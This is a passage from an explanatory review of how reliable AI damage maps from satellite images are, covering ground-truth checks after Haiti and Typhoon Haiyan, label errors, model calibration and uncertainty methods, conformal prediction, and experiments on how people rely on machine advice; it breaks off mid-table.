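The ground surveys had errors too. The ministry's teams overlooked badly damaged houses in poor neighbourhoods, possibly because rubble blocked the way, and they did not count buildings that had disappeared. They also recorded damage of 0–1% for 7% of the buildings they had classed as destroyed or dangerous. EEFIT's engineers assessed one house behind a locked gate from the street and gave it grade 2. People using either set of photographs gave it grade 4, possibly because of debris on the back of the roof, and their grade may have been more accurate.

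A small ground survey can still help correct a large map. *Validating Assessments of Seismic Damage Made from Remote Sensing* (2011) confirms from the 142 buildings that image-based assessments underestimated heavy damage and collapse in Haiti. EEFIT also discusses statistical methods that use a ground sample to improve estimates for many more buildings, and says they are promising but need more work.

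### Volunteers after Typhoon Haiyan

Image-based assessments can also exaggerate damage. IMPACT Initiatives' *Groundtruthing Open Street Map Building Damage Assessment* (2014) describes a field check of 1,340 buildings that volunteers had labelled from satellite images after Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in November 2013. Only 36% of the labels were right. The volunteers classed 33% of the buildings as destroyed, but field teams found that only 14% were.

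The published percentages allow an estimate of the errors at each level:

| Level found on the ground | Buildings given another label | Labels at this level that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 63% | 84% |
| Major damage | 70% | 60% |
| No damage or partial damage | 59% | 50% |

The volunteers thus missed most of the destroyed buildings while reporting more than twice as many as there were. IMPACT Initiatives suggests that news coverage may have led them to expect ruins. Overestimates were most common in Tacloban City, which the media covered heavily. Carles had none, although only 39% of its labels were right. Volunteers assessed Carles only after the researchers asked them to. But Carles also had a carefully checked map from before the storm, which may explain the lack of overestimates, so the effect of the news is uncertain.

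Some of the disagreement came from the field check. It began 20 days after the typhoon, when people may already have repaired some houses. The local students who graded the damage used a slightly different scale from the volunteers'. The researchers also re-examined a small sample of buildings that the volunteers had called undamaged and the field teams had found badly damaged. In most cases the satellite image seemed to show an intact building, so more careful volunteers would have made the same mistake.

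IMPACT Initiatives also cites a check after the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which people working from images missed 64% of the buildings that a field survey had found damaged. In EEFIT's Haiti sample, people using the vertical photographs saw no damage in 70% of the buildings in the two worst damage grades. EEFIT left open whether accuracy is consistent enough between disasters to allow correction factors, and these two results, though similar, are too few to answer that question.

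### Software checked against the ground

Few of these comparisons involve software. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) examined two models that mapped damage in three Turkish cities after the 2023 earthquakes, one from Microsoft and its partners and one from Google and the World Food Programme. Of the 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres studied, seven were damaged, and each model found three of them. The Microsoft model wrongly flagged two of the 31 undamaged facilities, and the Google model wrongly flagged one.

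Robinson and colleagues cite the 43% as a comparison with ground truth, but only the dialysis centres had ground data. Of the four damaged centres, the Microsoft model found none and the Google model found one. Two members of the study team judged hospital damage from satellite images. The Microsoft model found all three hospitals they judged damaged, and the Google model found two. Seven buildings are too few to prove much, and hospitals are large and easier to see, but the results are consistent with models and people missing the same kinds of damage in satellite images.

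The maps were more useful for neighbourhoods. Ramachandran and colleagues also tried counting a facility as damaged if its map cell was among the worst-hit quarter. The Microsoft map then identified five of the seven damaged facilities, with four false alarms, and the Google map identified four, with five false alarms.

### "Possibly damaged" as a record of doubt

Analysts who map damage by eye can record doubt by labelling a building "possibly damaged". This is one of four classes recommended by an international working group on emergency mapping, along with destroyed, damaged and no visible damage. Cioppa and colleagues report that analysts use it when nearby debris or a damaged building in the neighbourhood makes them suspect damage. They argue that the class describes uncertainty rather than a physical condition, and that it should be treated differently from the others in training and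 scoring.

Datasets often do not keep this class separate. BRIGHT merged most of these buildings into "intact", while Cioppa and colleagues match the class to xBD's "minor damage" in their comparison of labels. The same doubtful building could therefore count as intact in one test and damaged in another.

Suppose analysts mark 100 buildings as possibly damaged, and 40 of them are damaged. If a dataset labels all 100 as intact, 40 labels are wrong, and a model that correctly finds those 40 buildings is scored as making 40 false alarms. If it labels all 100 as damaged, 60 labels are wrong, and a model trained on them learns to report damage where analysts only suspected it. Analysts often suspected damage because of a building's surroundings, so these labels may also teach the model to infer a building's damage from the buildings around it.

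Both choices also lose the list of 100 buildings most in need of a closer look. A dataset could instead keep the class and report its results separately, or leave those buildings out of the main score and state how many there were, since leaving them out makes the test easier. UNOSAT accounted for some of the uncertainty in its Gaza housing estimate by counting a fifth of the homes in each possibly damaged building. That is a rough allowance, but it avoids treating possible damage as either certain or absent.

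### How label errors limit a score

Errors in the reference labels can make a good model look worse than a poor one. If 200 of 1,000 buildings are damaged, and people labelling the images find 140 of them but wrongly mark 16 of the 800 intact buildings as damaged, then 76 labels (7.6%) are wrong. Measured against those labels, a model that classified every building correctly would score 92.4% accuracy, while a model that reproduced the labels exactly, including their errors, would score 100%.

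| | Perfect model | Model that copies the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall measured against the labels | 90% | 100% |
| Precision measured against the labels | 70% | 100% |
| True recall | 100% | 70% |
| True precision | 100% | 90% |

A benchmark would rank the copying model first. The perfect model's 60 "false alarms" are the damaged buildings that the people missed.

For accuracy, the possible distortion has a simple limit:

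difference between measured and true accuracy ≤ share of labels that are wrong

With 7.6% of labels wrong, a model with a measured accuracy of 95% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 87% to 97%. True accuracy would be lowest if the model repeated all the labels' errors and added its own, and highest if it disagreed with the labels only where they were wrong. A model trained on labels with the same systematic errors is more likely to be near the low end. Testing on more images from the same source would not narrow the range.

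Experts who reviewed xBD found that 2–3% of the labels they sampled were wrong, but they could only correct errors visible in the images. The share that an inspector on the ground would dispute is unknown and could be much larger. Manzini and colleagues point out that a model with no errors on its own test labels could still disagree with labels from another source for 29% of buildings. They therefore question the value of a 10% improvement measured against image labels. Their doubt is well founded for minor and major damage, where the two sets of labels differ most, but not as a general rule, because an improvement in finding plainly collapsed buildings could still be useful.

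### Why field checks are rare in wars

A useful field check needs inspectors who can move freely soon after the image was taken. Fighting, unexploded weapons and closed borders often prevent this, and the side in control of an area may have reasons to limit what outsiders see. Insecurity can keep engineers away even without a war. After the August 2021 earthquake in Haiti, the pandemic and the security situation made it impractical for EEFIT to send a team from Britain, so it relied heavily on remote data, according to *Lessons for Remote Post-earthquake Reconnaissance from the 14 August 2021 Haiti Earthquake*.

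Ground checks also take time. The sample survey that Lemoine and colleagues used took two months, and each day in the field required another day of checking locations and records. In Gaza, the share of buildings that UNOSAT counted as destroyed more than doubled in the six weeks after 26 November 2023. An inspector arriving weeks after an image was taken could not easily tell whether the map had missed a damaged building or the building had been hit since.

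The war studies described earlier mostly used UNOSAT's labels as their reference, so they could not show where those labels were wrong. The Haiti surveys give some idea of the errors such maps can contain, but UNOSAT and its partners had sharper aerial photographs there, and earthquakes damage buildings differently from shells and bombs. For example, a missile that enters through a wall and burns out two floors may leave the roof untouched.

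When checks are possible, the buildings that inspectors can reach may not be typical. In Port-au-Prince, a team filmed houses from a car and compared 168 of them with the aerial map. The map had the right grade for 88% of these houses, compared with 73% of the buildings in the random ground survey. The car could film only buildings that faced a passable road with nothing blocking the view. In a war, a check limited to the streets that inspectors can safely reach could similarly make a map look more accurate than it is.

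## How a model can signal that it may be wrong

Field checks reach few buildings during a war, so people who use a damage map depend heavily on the software's warnings of possible errors. For these warnings to be useful, the model's confidence scores should be calibrated, meaning that on average they match how often the model is right. Wrong answers should also have lower scores than right ones, so that people know which buildings to check. A model can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Suppose 93% of a town's buildings are intact, and a model marks every building as intact with 93% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but because every building has the same score, users can't tell which 7% are wrong.

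Developers of satellite models have paid little attention to calibration. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reviewed 152 papers on foundation models for satellite images and found none that reported a measure of calibration. Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*, focused on the second requirement and tested whether uncertainty measures pick out wrong predictions and noisy parts of an image.

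### Where the confidence score comes from

A classifier first computes a raw score for each damage level. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities:

probability of a level = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all levels

If the raw scores for "intact", "damaged" and "destroyed" are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the confidence score is the highest of them, 84%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the model cannot output "none of these". A picture unlike anything in the training data can still produce a high confidence score.

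To measure calibration, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between accuracy and confidence)

For example, a model might get 90% of 600 answers right with an average confidence of 95%, and 60% of another 400 right with an average confidence of 70%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. A few destroyed buildings hardly affect this figure, even if the model is badly overconfident about all of them.

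The Brier score for a building is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each damage level and the truth, which counts as 1 for the right level and 0 for the others. It ranges from 0 for a certain and correct answer to 2 for a certain and wrong one. The building with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% scores 0.04 if it is intact and 1.64 if it is destroyed.

Developers usually correct overconfidence with temperature scaling. They divide all raw scores by one number, the temperature, choosing the value that best fits a set of labelled images kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, the probabilities in the example become 63%, 23% and 14%. Scaling never changes which level is most probable. With only two levels, it doesn't change the ranking of buildings by confidence either, so a team that reviews the tenth with the lowest confidence would review the same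 buildings as before.

Confidence also depends on how common damage was in the training data. The model behind *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* was trained on a balanced set of damaged and undamaged examples, although damage is rare in most of the country. If its scores were well calibrated on such balanced data, a pixel that just reached the national map's threshold of 0.655 would have odds of damage of about 1.9 to 1. Where only 2.7% of pixels are damaged, the base-rate correction described earlier lowers that pixel's probability of damage to about 5%. The threshold therefore doesn't represent a 65.5% chance of damage, but it is useful for trading misses against false alarms, and the online tool has a slider for this.

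### Doubt about the image and doubt from missing training data

A blurred patch on a roof could be a hole or a tarpaulin, and more training wouldn't settle which, because the image lacks the detail. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the image is clear but the training data had few buildings like the one shown. A single softmax score mixes the two, so it can't indicate whether the case needs a better image or needs local labels or a person who knows the area.

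An ensemble can help separate them. The developer trains several models that differ in their random starting points, or in the samples of data they learn from, and compares their answers. The models tend to agree on the kinds of building that were common in training and have more room to differ on others. Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, use entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability:

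entropy = −sum of (probability × log of probability)

doubt about the image = average entropy of the separate models' predictions

doubt from missing training data = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

If four models all give a house a 50% probability of damage, each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does their average. The difference between the two entropies is zero, so all the uncertainty comes from the image. If two models give 95% and two give 5%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. But each prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the remaining 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the models, which suggests a lack of training data.

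Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on the same images can share the same fault. If they all classify a house largely by its neighbours, as in the tests by Guo and colleagues, they may all give the same wrong answer.

Dropout sampling needs less computation than an ensemble because it uses only one network. It runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a different random part each time, and uses the spread of answers to measure uncertainty. In *BayeSiamMTL*, Hertel, Wani and colleagues (2025) report that dropout sampling gave overconfident ranges in their earlier work. For damage assessment, they instead replace the fixed settings in part of the network with probability distributions and draw new settings for each run. Their F1 scores stabilized after seven runs, but the full spread of probabilities took 82. A team that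 did only ten runs to save time would therefore get a sound damage map but unreliable measures of uncertainty.

On xBD, with three damage levels, the best version of this model had a macro-F1 of 84%, compared with 77% for an ordinary network of the same design. Hertel and colleagues then tested both on images neither had trained on, aerial photographs of Germany's Ahr valley after the 2021 floods. The published scores there are 41% and 33%, but they include an "invalid" class that does not occur in xBD and on which both models scored almost zero. Without that class, the scores are about 54% and 44%, which still puts the new model 30 percentage points below its xBD score. Part of its advantage over the ordinary network probably comes from an extra round of training, since a version without that round scored slightly below the ordinary network on xBD. These scores don't measure whether the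 model's doubtful answers were the wrong ones.

### Recognising unfamiliar images and places

Other methods disregard the model's answer and measure how far a new image lies from the training data. They address missing training data only, because a blurred picture of a common kind of roof may still count as familiar. The comparison uses the network's features, the internal numbers into which it converts an image. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues sort the features of the training images into 64 clusters and calculate:

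unfamiliarity = distance to the nearest cluster centre ÷ average distance of that cluster's own images from its centre

An image with a value of 3 lies three times as far out as a typical member of the cluster.

Meyer and Pebesma (2021) proposed a similar measure for maps, called the area of applicability. It applies to models that predict something at each point from local conditions such as elevation and rainfall. The method puts these conditions on a common scale, weights each by its importance to the model, and calculates:

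dissimilarity index = distance to the nearest training point ÷ average distance between training points

Distance here means difference in conditions, not kilometres. To set the threshold, the method calculates the index for each training point, comparing it only with points from other parts of the cross-validation (repeated testing on data left out of training), and takes the highest value that is not an outlier. Places above the threshold lie outside the area of applicability, and the mapmaker can leave them blank. Inside the area, the error rate from cross-validation should hold on average.

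A damage map could use the same idea to shade whole districts as unreliable, but somebody would have to choose conditions that affect the model's errors. Elevation and land cover are easy to obtain but may be poor choices. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues found that their system for mapping burnt land was better at separating good maps from bad ones when they left such information out. Its score rose from 0.79 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

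*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) used xBD to test a method for detecting unfamiliar images. The method clusters features from the training images together with features from unlabelled images of unknown origin. It counts unknown images as unfamiliar if their cluster contains few training images, then trains a small classifier to recognise such images. The detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one. The score was 1.00 when floods in Nepal were familiar and floods in the American Midwest were not, and 0.93 for two wildfires in California, which look more alike.

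In the paper's comparison, the method scored an average of 0.98 over seven tests with new places, dates or disasters, while five rivals scored 0.88 to 0.95. However, the method's separate results for the seven tests average only about 0.95, so it may be no better than the best rival. Ordinary softmax confidence, one of the rivals, scored 0.92, so low confidence can be a fairly good sign that an image comes from somewhere new.

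Recognising that a place is new to a model is different from finding the model's errors. Ekim and colleagues did not test whether the model made more mistakes on the unfamiliar xBD images. If a whole city is new to the model, a good detector will flag every building in it, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Such a flag can justify holding back a map or collecting local labels, but it doesn't show which houses a reviewer should check first. The detector's main advantage is speed. Ekim and colleagues estimate that one graphics processor could screen 10-metre-resolution images of mainland Africa in under four hours, before anyone runs the full model.

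### Sets of answers with a stated coverage

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers in place of a single one. Its coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer, and the user chooses the target, often 90%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes split conformal prediction as one of the most common forms. For damage levels it could work like this:

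1. Set aside some labelled buildings that the model did not train on, for instance 999.
2. For each of them, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true level.
3. Sort these numbers from low to high. For 90% coverage, the cut-off is the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.9, the 900th.
4. For a new building, include every level for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off.

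If the cut-off is 0.80, the set contains every level with a probability of at least 20%. A building with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% gets only "intact". A building with 55%, 35% and 10% gets "intact or damaged", much like the analysts' label "possibly damaged". *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a traffic accident that resembled a fire because of the lighting, so the set contained both labels. The paper recommends that experts examine sets with more than one label. Because the sets come from the model's probabilities, their size does not show whether the doubt is about the image or due to missing training data.

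The method works with any trained classifier, as *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) points out, though a poor one needs larger sets. But the coverage guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new building could just as well have been one of those set aside. Its number is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 900 of 1,000 positions.

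A new town breaks this assumption. If unfamiliar roofs push the number for the true level above 0.80 in 35% of cases, the sets include the true level only 65% of the time. The sets may not grow when this happens, because a model that assigns high confidence to a wrong label still produces sets with a single label, so the map looks as certain as before.

Coverage can fail when the mix of classes changes, even if the buildings in each class look the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed this effect with medical images by changing only how common each class was. It happens because the guarantee applies to all cases together, not to each class separately. Suppose the prediction sets include the correct damage level for 95% of intact buildings and 50% of damaged ones. Overall coverage is then 90.5% in a town where 10% of buildings are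 damaged, and 77% in a town where 40% are.

*Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested coverage on satellite images of land and building use in 62 categories, with a target of 90%. Overall coverage was 88.6%, and the median set had about seven labels. Coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania but lower in Asia and Europe, even though the training and calibration images came from all five regions. Seven labels out of 62 narrow the choice considerably, but a set with three of four damage levels would be almost useless to a rescue team.

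In a similar test, *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that calibrating on regions with plentiful data, such as Europe and the Americas, gave lower coverage in the worst-served region than calibrating on regions with little data, which produced larger prediction sets. A method calibrated on data from every region kept coverage at the target in all of them.

The proposed corrections all need some information about the new place:

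- **Weights.** *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data. The weights have to be accurate, and buildings that look alike must have the same probability of damage in both places. That second condition fails when damage is simply more common in the new town. If no calibration building resembles the new ones, there is nothing to give more weight to.
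- **Recent examples.** The same paper describes a variant for gradual change, which gives more weight to recent calibration data. It might suit a long war in one area if analysts keep adding labels, but not a sudden move to another city.
- **Unlabelled images.** Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the model's own answers on new images as provisional labels. Their guarantee needs a limit on how much the appearance of each class has changed, and the sets become larger. They tested the method on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs.
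- **Local labels.** *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* suggests collecting a new calibration set in each new setting.

Labelling a random sample of buildings from the new town is the safest choice, because it restores the assumption behind the guarantee. A small sample still leaves some uncertainty. With 99 labelled buildings and a target of 90%, the true coverage in the town would usually lie between about 83% and 95%.

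### How many errors a review catches on familiar data

Abstention means that the software withholds its least reliable answers and passes them to a person. Its value depends on how many errors are among the answers it withholds:

share of errors caught = 1 − (share of results kept × error rate among those kept) ÷ overall error rate

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues tried this with maps of burnt land, floods and landslides. They counted a map tile as a failure if its F1 was below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides. A small decision tree combined ensemble disagreement, unfamiliarity and geographic conditions to choose the tiles for review. Their published failure rates give the following results:

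| | Burnt land | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures among all tiles | 33% | 21% | 53% |
| Share of failures caught by reviewing 25% of tiles | 49% | 47% | 33% |
| Share of failures caught by reviewing 50% of tiles | 86% | 75% | 60% |

Choosing tiles at random would catch 25% and 50% of the failures, so the system clearly helped with burnt land and floods but much less with landslides, where the test had only 68 tiles. Combining signals mattered less than the paper suggests, since it beat the best single signal in only two of the six cases in the table, one of them by a tiny margin. Most of the benefit seems to come from ensemble disagreement, since the decision tree used it in all 30 repeated runs for every task.

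Someone also has to choose the unit that reviewers receive. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) warns that withholding predictions for single pixels leaves scattered fragments that may be impractical for people to review. Whole buildings are a more natural unit for damage maps, although averaging uncertainty over a building can hide one doubtful corner.

A second source of evidence can provide a stronger flag than the model's own confidence. Yang and Zou (2026), in *When Satellite and Street Views Disagree*, trained one model on overhead images and another on photographs from the ground, then looked for cases where the two gave different damage levels. Their accuracy figures make it possible to estimate how many of the overhead model's errors a review of these cases would reach:

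| | Eaton wildfire | Hurricane Ian | Hurricane Milton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the two models disagree | 10% | 33% | 26% |
| Overhead model's error rate | 7% | 35% | 28% |
| Share of its errors among the disagreements | 71% | 60% | 55% |

After the wildfire, reviewing 10% of cases would have covered about 70% of the overhead model's errors. But the ground photographs there came from official inspectors, who had already visited each building. The hurricane photographs came from street-view cameras and seldom showed a building prominently. Also, 299 of the 300 test cases for Hurricane Ian came from the same camera runs as training images, so these results describe performance under conditions similar to those in training.

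In a war, photographs of every house are unlikely to exist. A cheaper option is to compare overlapping satellite scenes, as Robinson and colleagues did with HASTE after the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026. For each building, the platform recorded any disagreement between scenes so that people could examine it later. This can reveal errors caused by shadow or viewing angle, but not damage that is invisible in every scene.

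A map of the model's uncertainty can also differ greatly from a map of damage. Yang and Zou found that average uncertainty after the wildfire was lower in the worst-hit areas, because a plot burnt to the ground is easy to classify. Reviewers who prioritize low-confidence predictions may therefore spend little time on the streets with the most destruction.

### What happens when the images change

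Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained networks on four collections of satellite and aerial images, first clean and then with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths. On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and calibration error was below 0.04. At the middle strength of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%. Almost all the networks became overconfident, and calibration error rose to 0.40 for those pretrained on satellite images and 0.24 for those pretrained on everyday photographs.

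Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that the satellite networks did worse because their features changed less when the image deteriorated, which may have kept their confidence high. One network in their test does not fit this explanation.

The usual remedies did little. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, left the satellite networks' calibration error at 0.40. Ensembles helped somewhat under moderate cloud but worsened one network's calibration under the heaviest cloud. The models in each ensemble shared a pretrained network and differed only in a small final layer, so ensembles of separately trained networks might do better. Replacing that layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method with a built-in measure of uncertainty, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

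Lehmann and colleagues also removed the least confident 10% of answers and measured the accuracy of the rest. The gain in accuracy shrank to zero as the images got worse. At that point, reviewing the least confident 10% of answers catches only 10% of the errors, no more than reviewing a random 10% would.

These experiments show that a model's confidence can stay high after its accuracy has collapsed. However, they degrade familiar images rather than test the model on a new region. No model could identify the ground through complete cloud, and a separate cloud detector would catch that case. The figures are also not error rates for damage maps, because the images show types of land and scene rather than damaged buildings.

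This example uses invented numbers to show what that would mean for a review team. In both places, the software produces 10,000 results, and the team checks the 1,000 with the lowest confidence and corrects every error it sees.

| Invented example | At home | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 results | 600 | 2,000 |
| Errors caught in the 1,000 reviewed | 360 | 400 |
| Share of all errors caught | 60% | 20% |
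| Errors left in the other 9,000 | 240 | 1,600 |
| Error rate in the other 9,000 | 2.7% | 17.8% |

The reviewers would have no reason to notice the difference. At home, 36% of the results they check are wrong, compared with 40% in the new region, so the flag seems to work slightly better there. To discover the problem, they would also have to check some confident results. In a random sample of 200 from the other 9,000, they could expect about five errors at home and about 36 in the new region.

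### Errors that no confidence score can reveal

A confidence score describes how well a label fits an image, so it does not reflect the image's age. A model may be justifiably 99% confident that an apartment block is intact in last month's picture, even if a missile hit the block yesterday. The software therefore has to include the image's date on the finished map.

Damage that is invisible from above causes a similar problem. A model trained on labels made from satellite images learns to classify buildings with such damage as intact with high confidence, and a calibration test against those labels would count this classification as correct. The models in an ensemble would all produce the same answer, and a detector of unfamiliar images would not flag the building because its roof looks normal.

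Errors can also arise after the model has classified the image. Robinson and colleagues note that HASTE does not count rubble outside a building's outline as damage to that building, so it can miss a damaged house even if the model has classified every pixel correctly. A house missing from the footprint map gets no result and therefore no confidence score. Finding it requires comparing the footprint map with a newer map or with the image itself.

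## Experiments with people who see the machine's doubt

A confidence score prevents an error only if someone notices the score and changes a decision that would have been wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, makes this less likely. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A rescue team makes the first kind of error if it goes to a wrongly marked house, and the second if it skips a ruined street because the map shows no damage there.

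In the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct output from their combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner. A useful display therefore has to lead people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

### Trained radar analysts

Few experiments have tested trained image analysts, and the two closest to satellite work had only 12 participants each. *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) tested expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force on radar images. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, a mix of targets and distractors, and red boxes marked the objects that the software had supposedly picked out. The researchers told the analysts what share of the boxes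 were right. The analysts also worked through similar images without boxes.

| Share of boxes that were right | Targets found, without and with boxes | Distractors wrongly marked, without and with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% → 71% | 18% → 27% |
| 50% | 69% → 69% | 24% → 23% |
| 33% | 66% → 52% | 26% → 21% |

With the most reliable boxes, the analysts found more targets but also marked more distractors. With the least reliable boxes, both rates fell. The boxes seem to have changed how willing the analysts were to call something a target, rather than how well they could tell targets from distractors. Researchers measure that ability with a number called d′:

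d′ = z(share of targets found) − z(share of distractors wrongly marked)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. An analyst who finds 69% of targets and mistakes 31% of distractors for targets has a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. If the analyst becomes more willing to say "target" and now finds 84% of targets but mistakes 50% of distractors for them, d′ is still 1 − 0 = 1. Setter and colleagues found that reliability had no significant effect on the change in d′, although a test with 12 people could easily miss a modest effect. The stated reliability also changed with the actual reliability, so the analysts may have reacted partly to the errors they noticed and not only to the stated figure.

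*Encoding and Displaying ATR Designations in SAR Images* describes a test of three ways to display marked objects. One display showed each object's confidence level (below 0.70, about 0.80 or over 0.90) as a number, and another showed it as one of three shapes. The third put the same ellipse around every object, without a confidence level. The 12 expert analysts paid attention to the levels, accepting fewer objects as confidence fell. But they performed about equally well with all three displays, and made slightly fewer false alarms with the plain ellipses.

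Both studies nevertheless argue that confidence levels should help in practice, because analysts would more readily accept objects that really are more likely to be targets. An invented example shows how large the benefit might be. Software marks 100 objects, of which 70 are targets, and gives half of them high confidence. An analyst with a d′ of 1 either treats all the objects alike or more readily accepts those with high confidence, using the two pairs of rates given above. In the second case, the analyst is stricter with low-confidence objects, accepting 50% of targets and 16% of distractors.

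| Invented example | Targets accepted, out of 70 | Distractors accepted, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst ignores confidence | 48 | 9 |
| Analyst uses it, and 90% of high-confidence and 50% of low-confidence objects are targets | 50 | 6 |
| Analyst uses it, but 70% of both groups are targets | 47 | 10 |

Even accurate confidence levels bring only a modest gain here, which a test with 12 analysts might not detect. When the levels carry no information, using them does slight harm. Jones, Trumbo and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, report a similar pattern in a visual search task. Random confidence values probably harmed performance, while non-random values probably sustained accuracy over time better than no values did. Well-calibrated values helped no more than values that were too high or too low. That would make sense if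 people mainly use confidence to decide which objects to examine closely, since an overconfident model can still rank the objects correctly.

### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Much larger experiments have used people without image training. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

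In this experiment, "confidence" meant a description of the adviser, not a score for each image. Some people read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", while others read that its testing and training were still under way. People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the adviser as extensively tested and trained raised that rate by only 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI, about half the effect of making the task harder. Familiarity with AI mattered more. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 19% for the least familiar people, 29% for those with some familiarity and 22% for the most familiar.

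Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They estimated how often people switched to a wrong answer when the AI's advice was wrong, using rounds in which the aircraft was visible enough to check. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they put the rate at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

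Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, possibly due to military training. The cadets did pay attention to the description, but it couldn't help them because the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. They also got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. The statistical adjustment included practice scores, but it can't remove every difference between two groups surveyed three years apart.

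The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The public group's total of 1,592 rounds is close to the 1,560 expected if it includes every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the person's first answer. In that case, someone who started with the right answer and kept it would count as rejecting correct advice.

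### How a machine's answer changes what people see

A box on an image directs attention to one place and away from others. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, asked online participants to find a perfect letter T among similar shapes on a cloudy background. People without help found about 74% of the targets. Another group saw boxes from a simulated model that was right in 50% to 95% of images. When the model missed a target, this group was less likely to find it than the people without help.

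More accurate models improved overall results but made people less careful. Participants were worse at noticing that a box contained the wrong letter when they used the 95% accurate model than when they used the 50% accurate one, even though they only had to look inside the box. Among those using the 50% model, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly in 67% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 85% for people who judged its accuracy correctly. Telling users how often a model fails may therefore help. The comparison doesn't prove this, because careful people may also be better at judging a model.

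Expertise can offer some protection against an aid's errors. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, describes a test in which people looked for cooling towers in photographs with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Wrong output made novices less accurate than they were without the aid, but it didn't reduce the accuracy of a small group of nuclear fuel experts. Gastelum and colleagues warn that experts may behave more like novices when they assess unfamiliar equipment.

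The machine's influence can also be strong when people answer first. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw images marked as containing enemies or civilians and had to remember how one of them had been marked. They answered, heard or read a robot's answer, and then answered again. The robot's answers were random, and its introduction included a warning that it could make mistakes.

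| | University sample, 135 people | Online sample, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot contradicted them | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right after a contradiction | 54% | 41% |

People who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement gave them no information about whether they were right. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) raises a related concern that people's self-confidence may move towards the confidence an AI displays without any change in their ability, which would make a reviewer's confidence a poor check on the AI's.

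The most harmful errors are those the model makes with high confidence. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) gives results for 15 images of skin lesions that people classified as cancerous or benign. Averaging its figures by whether the AI was right gives:

| | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|
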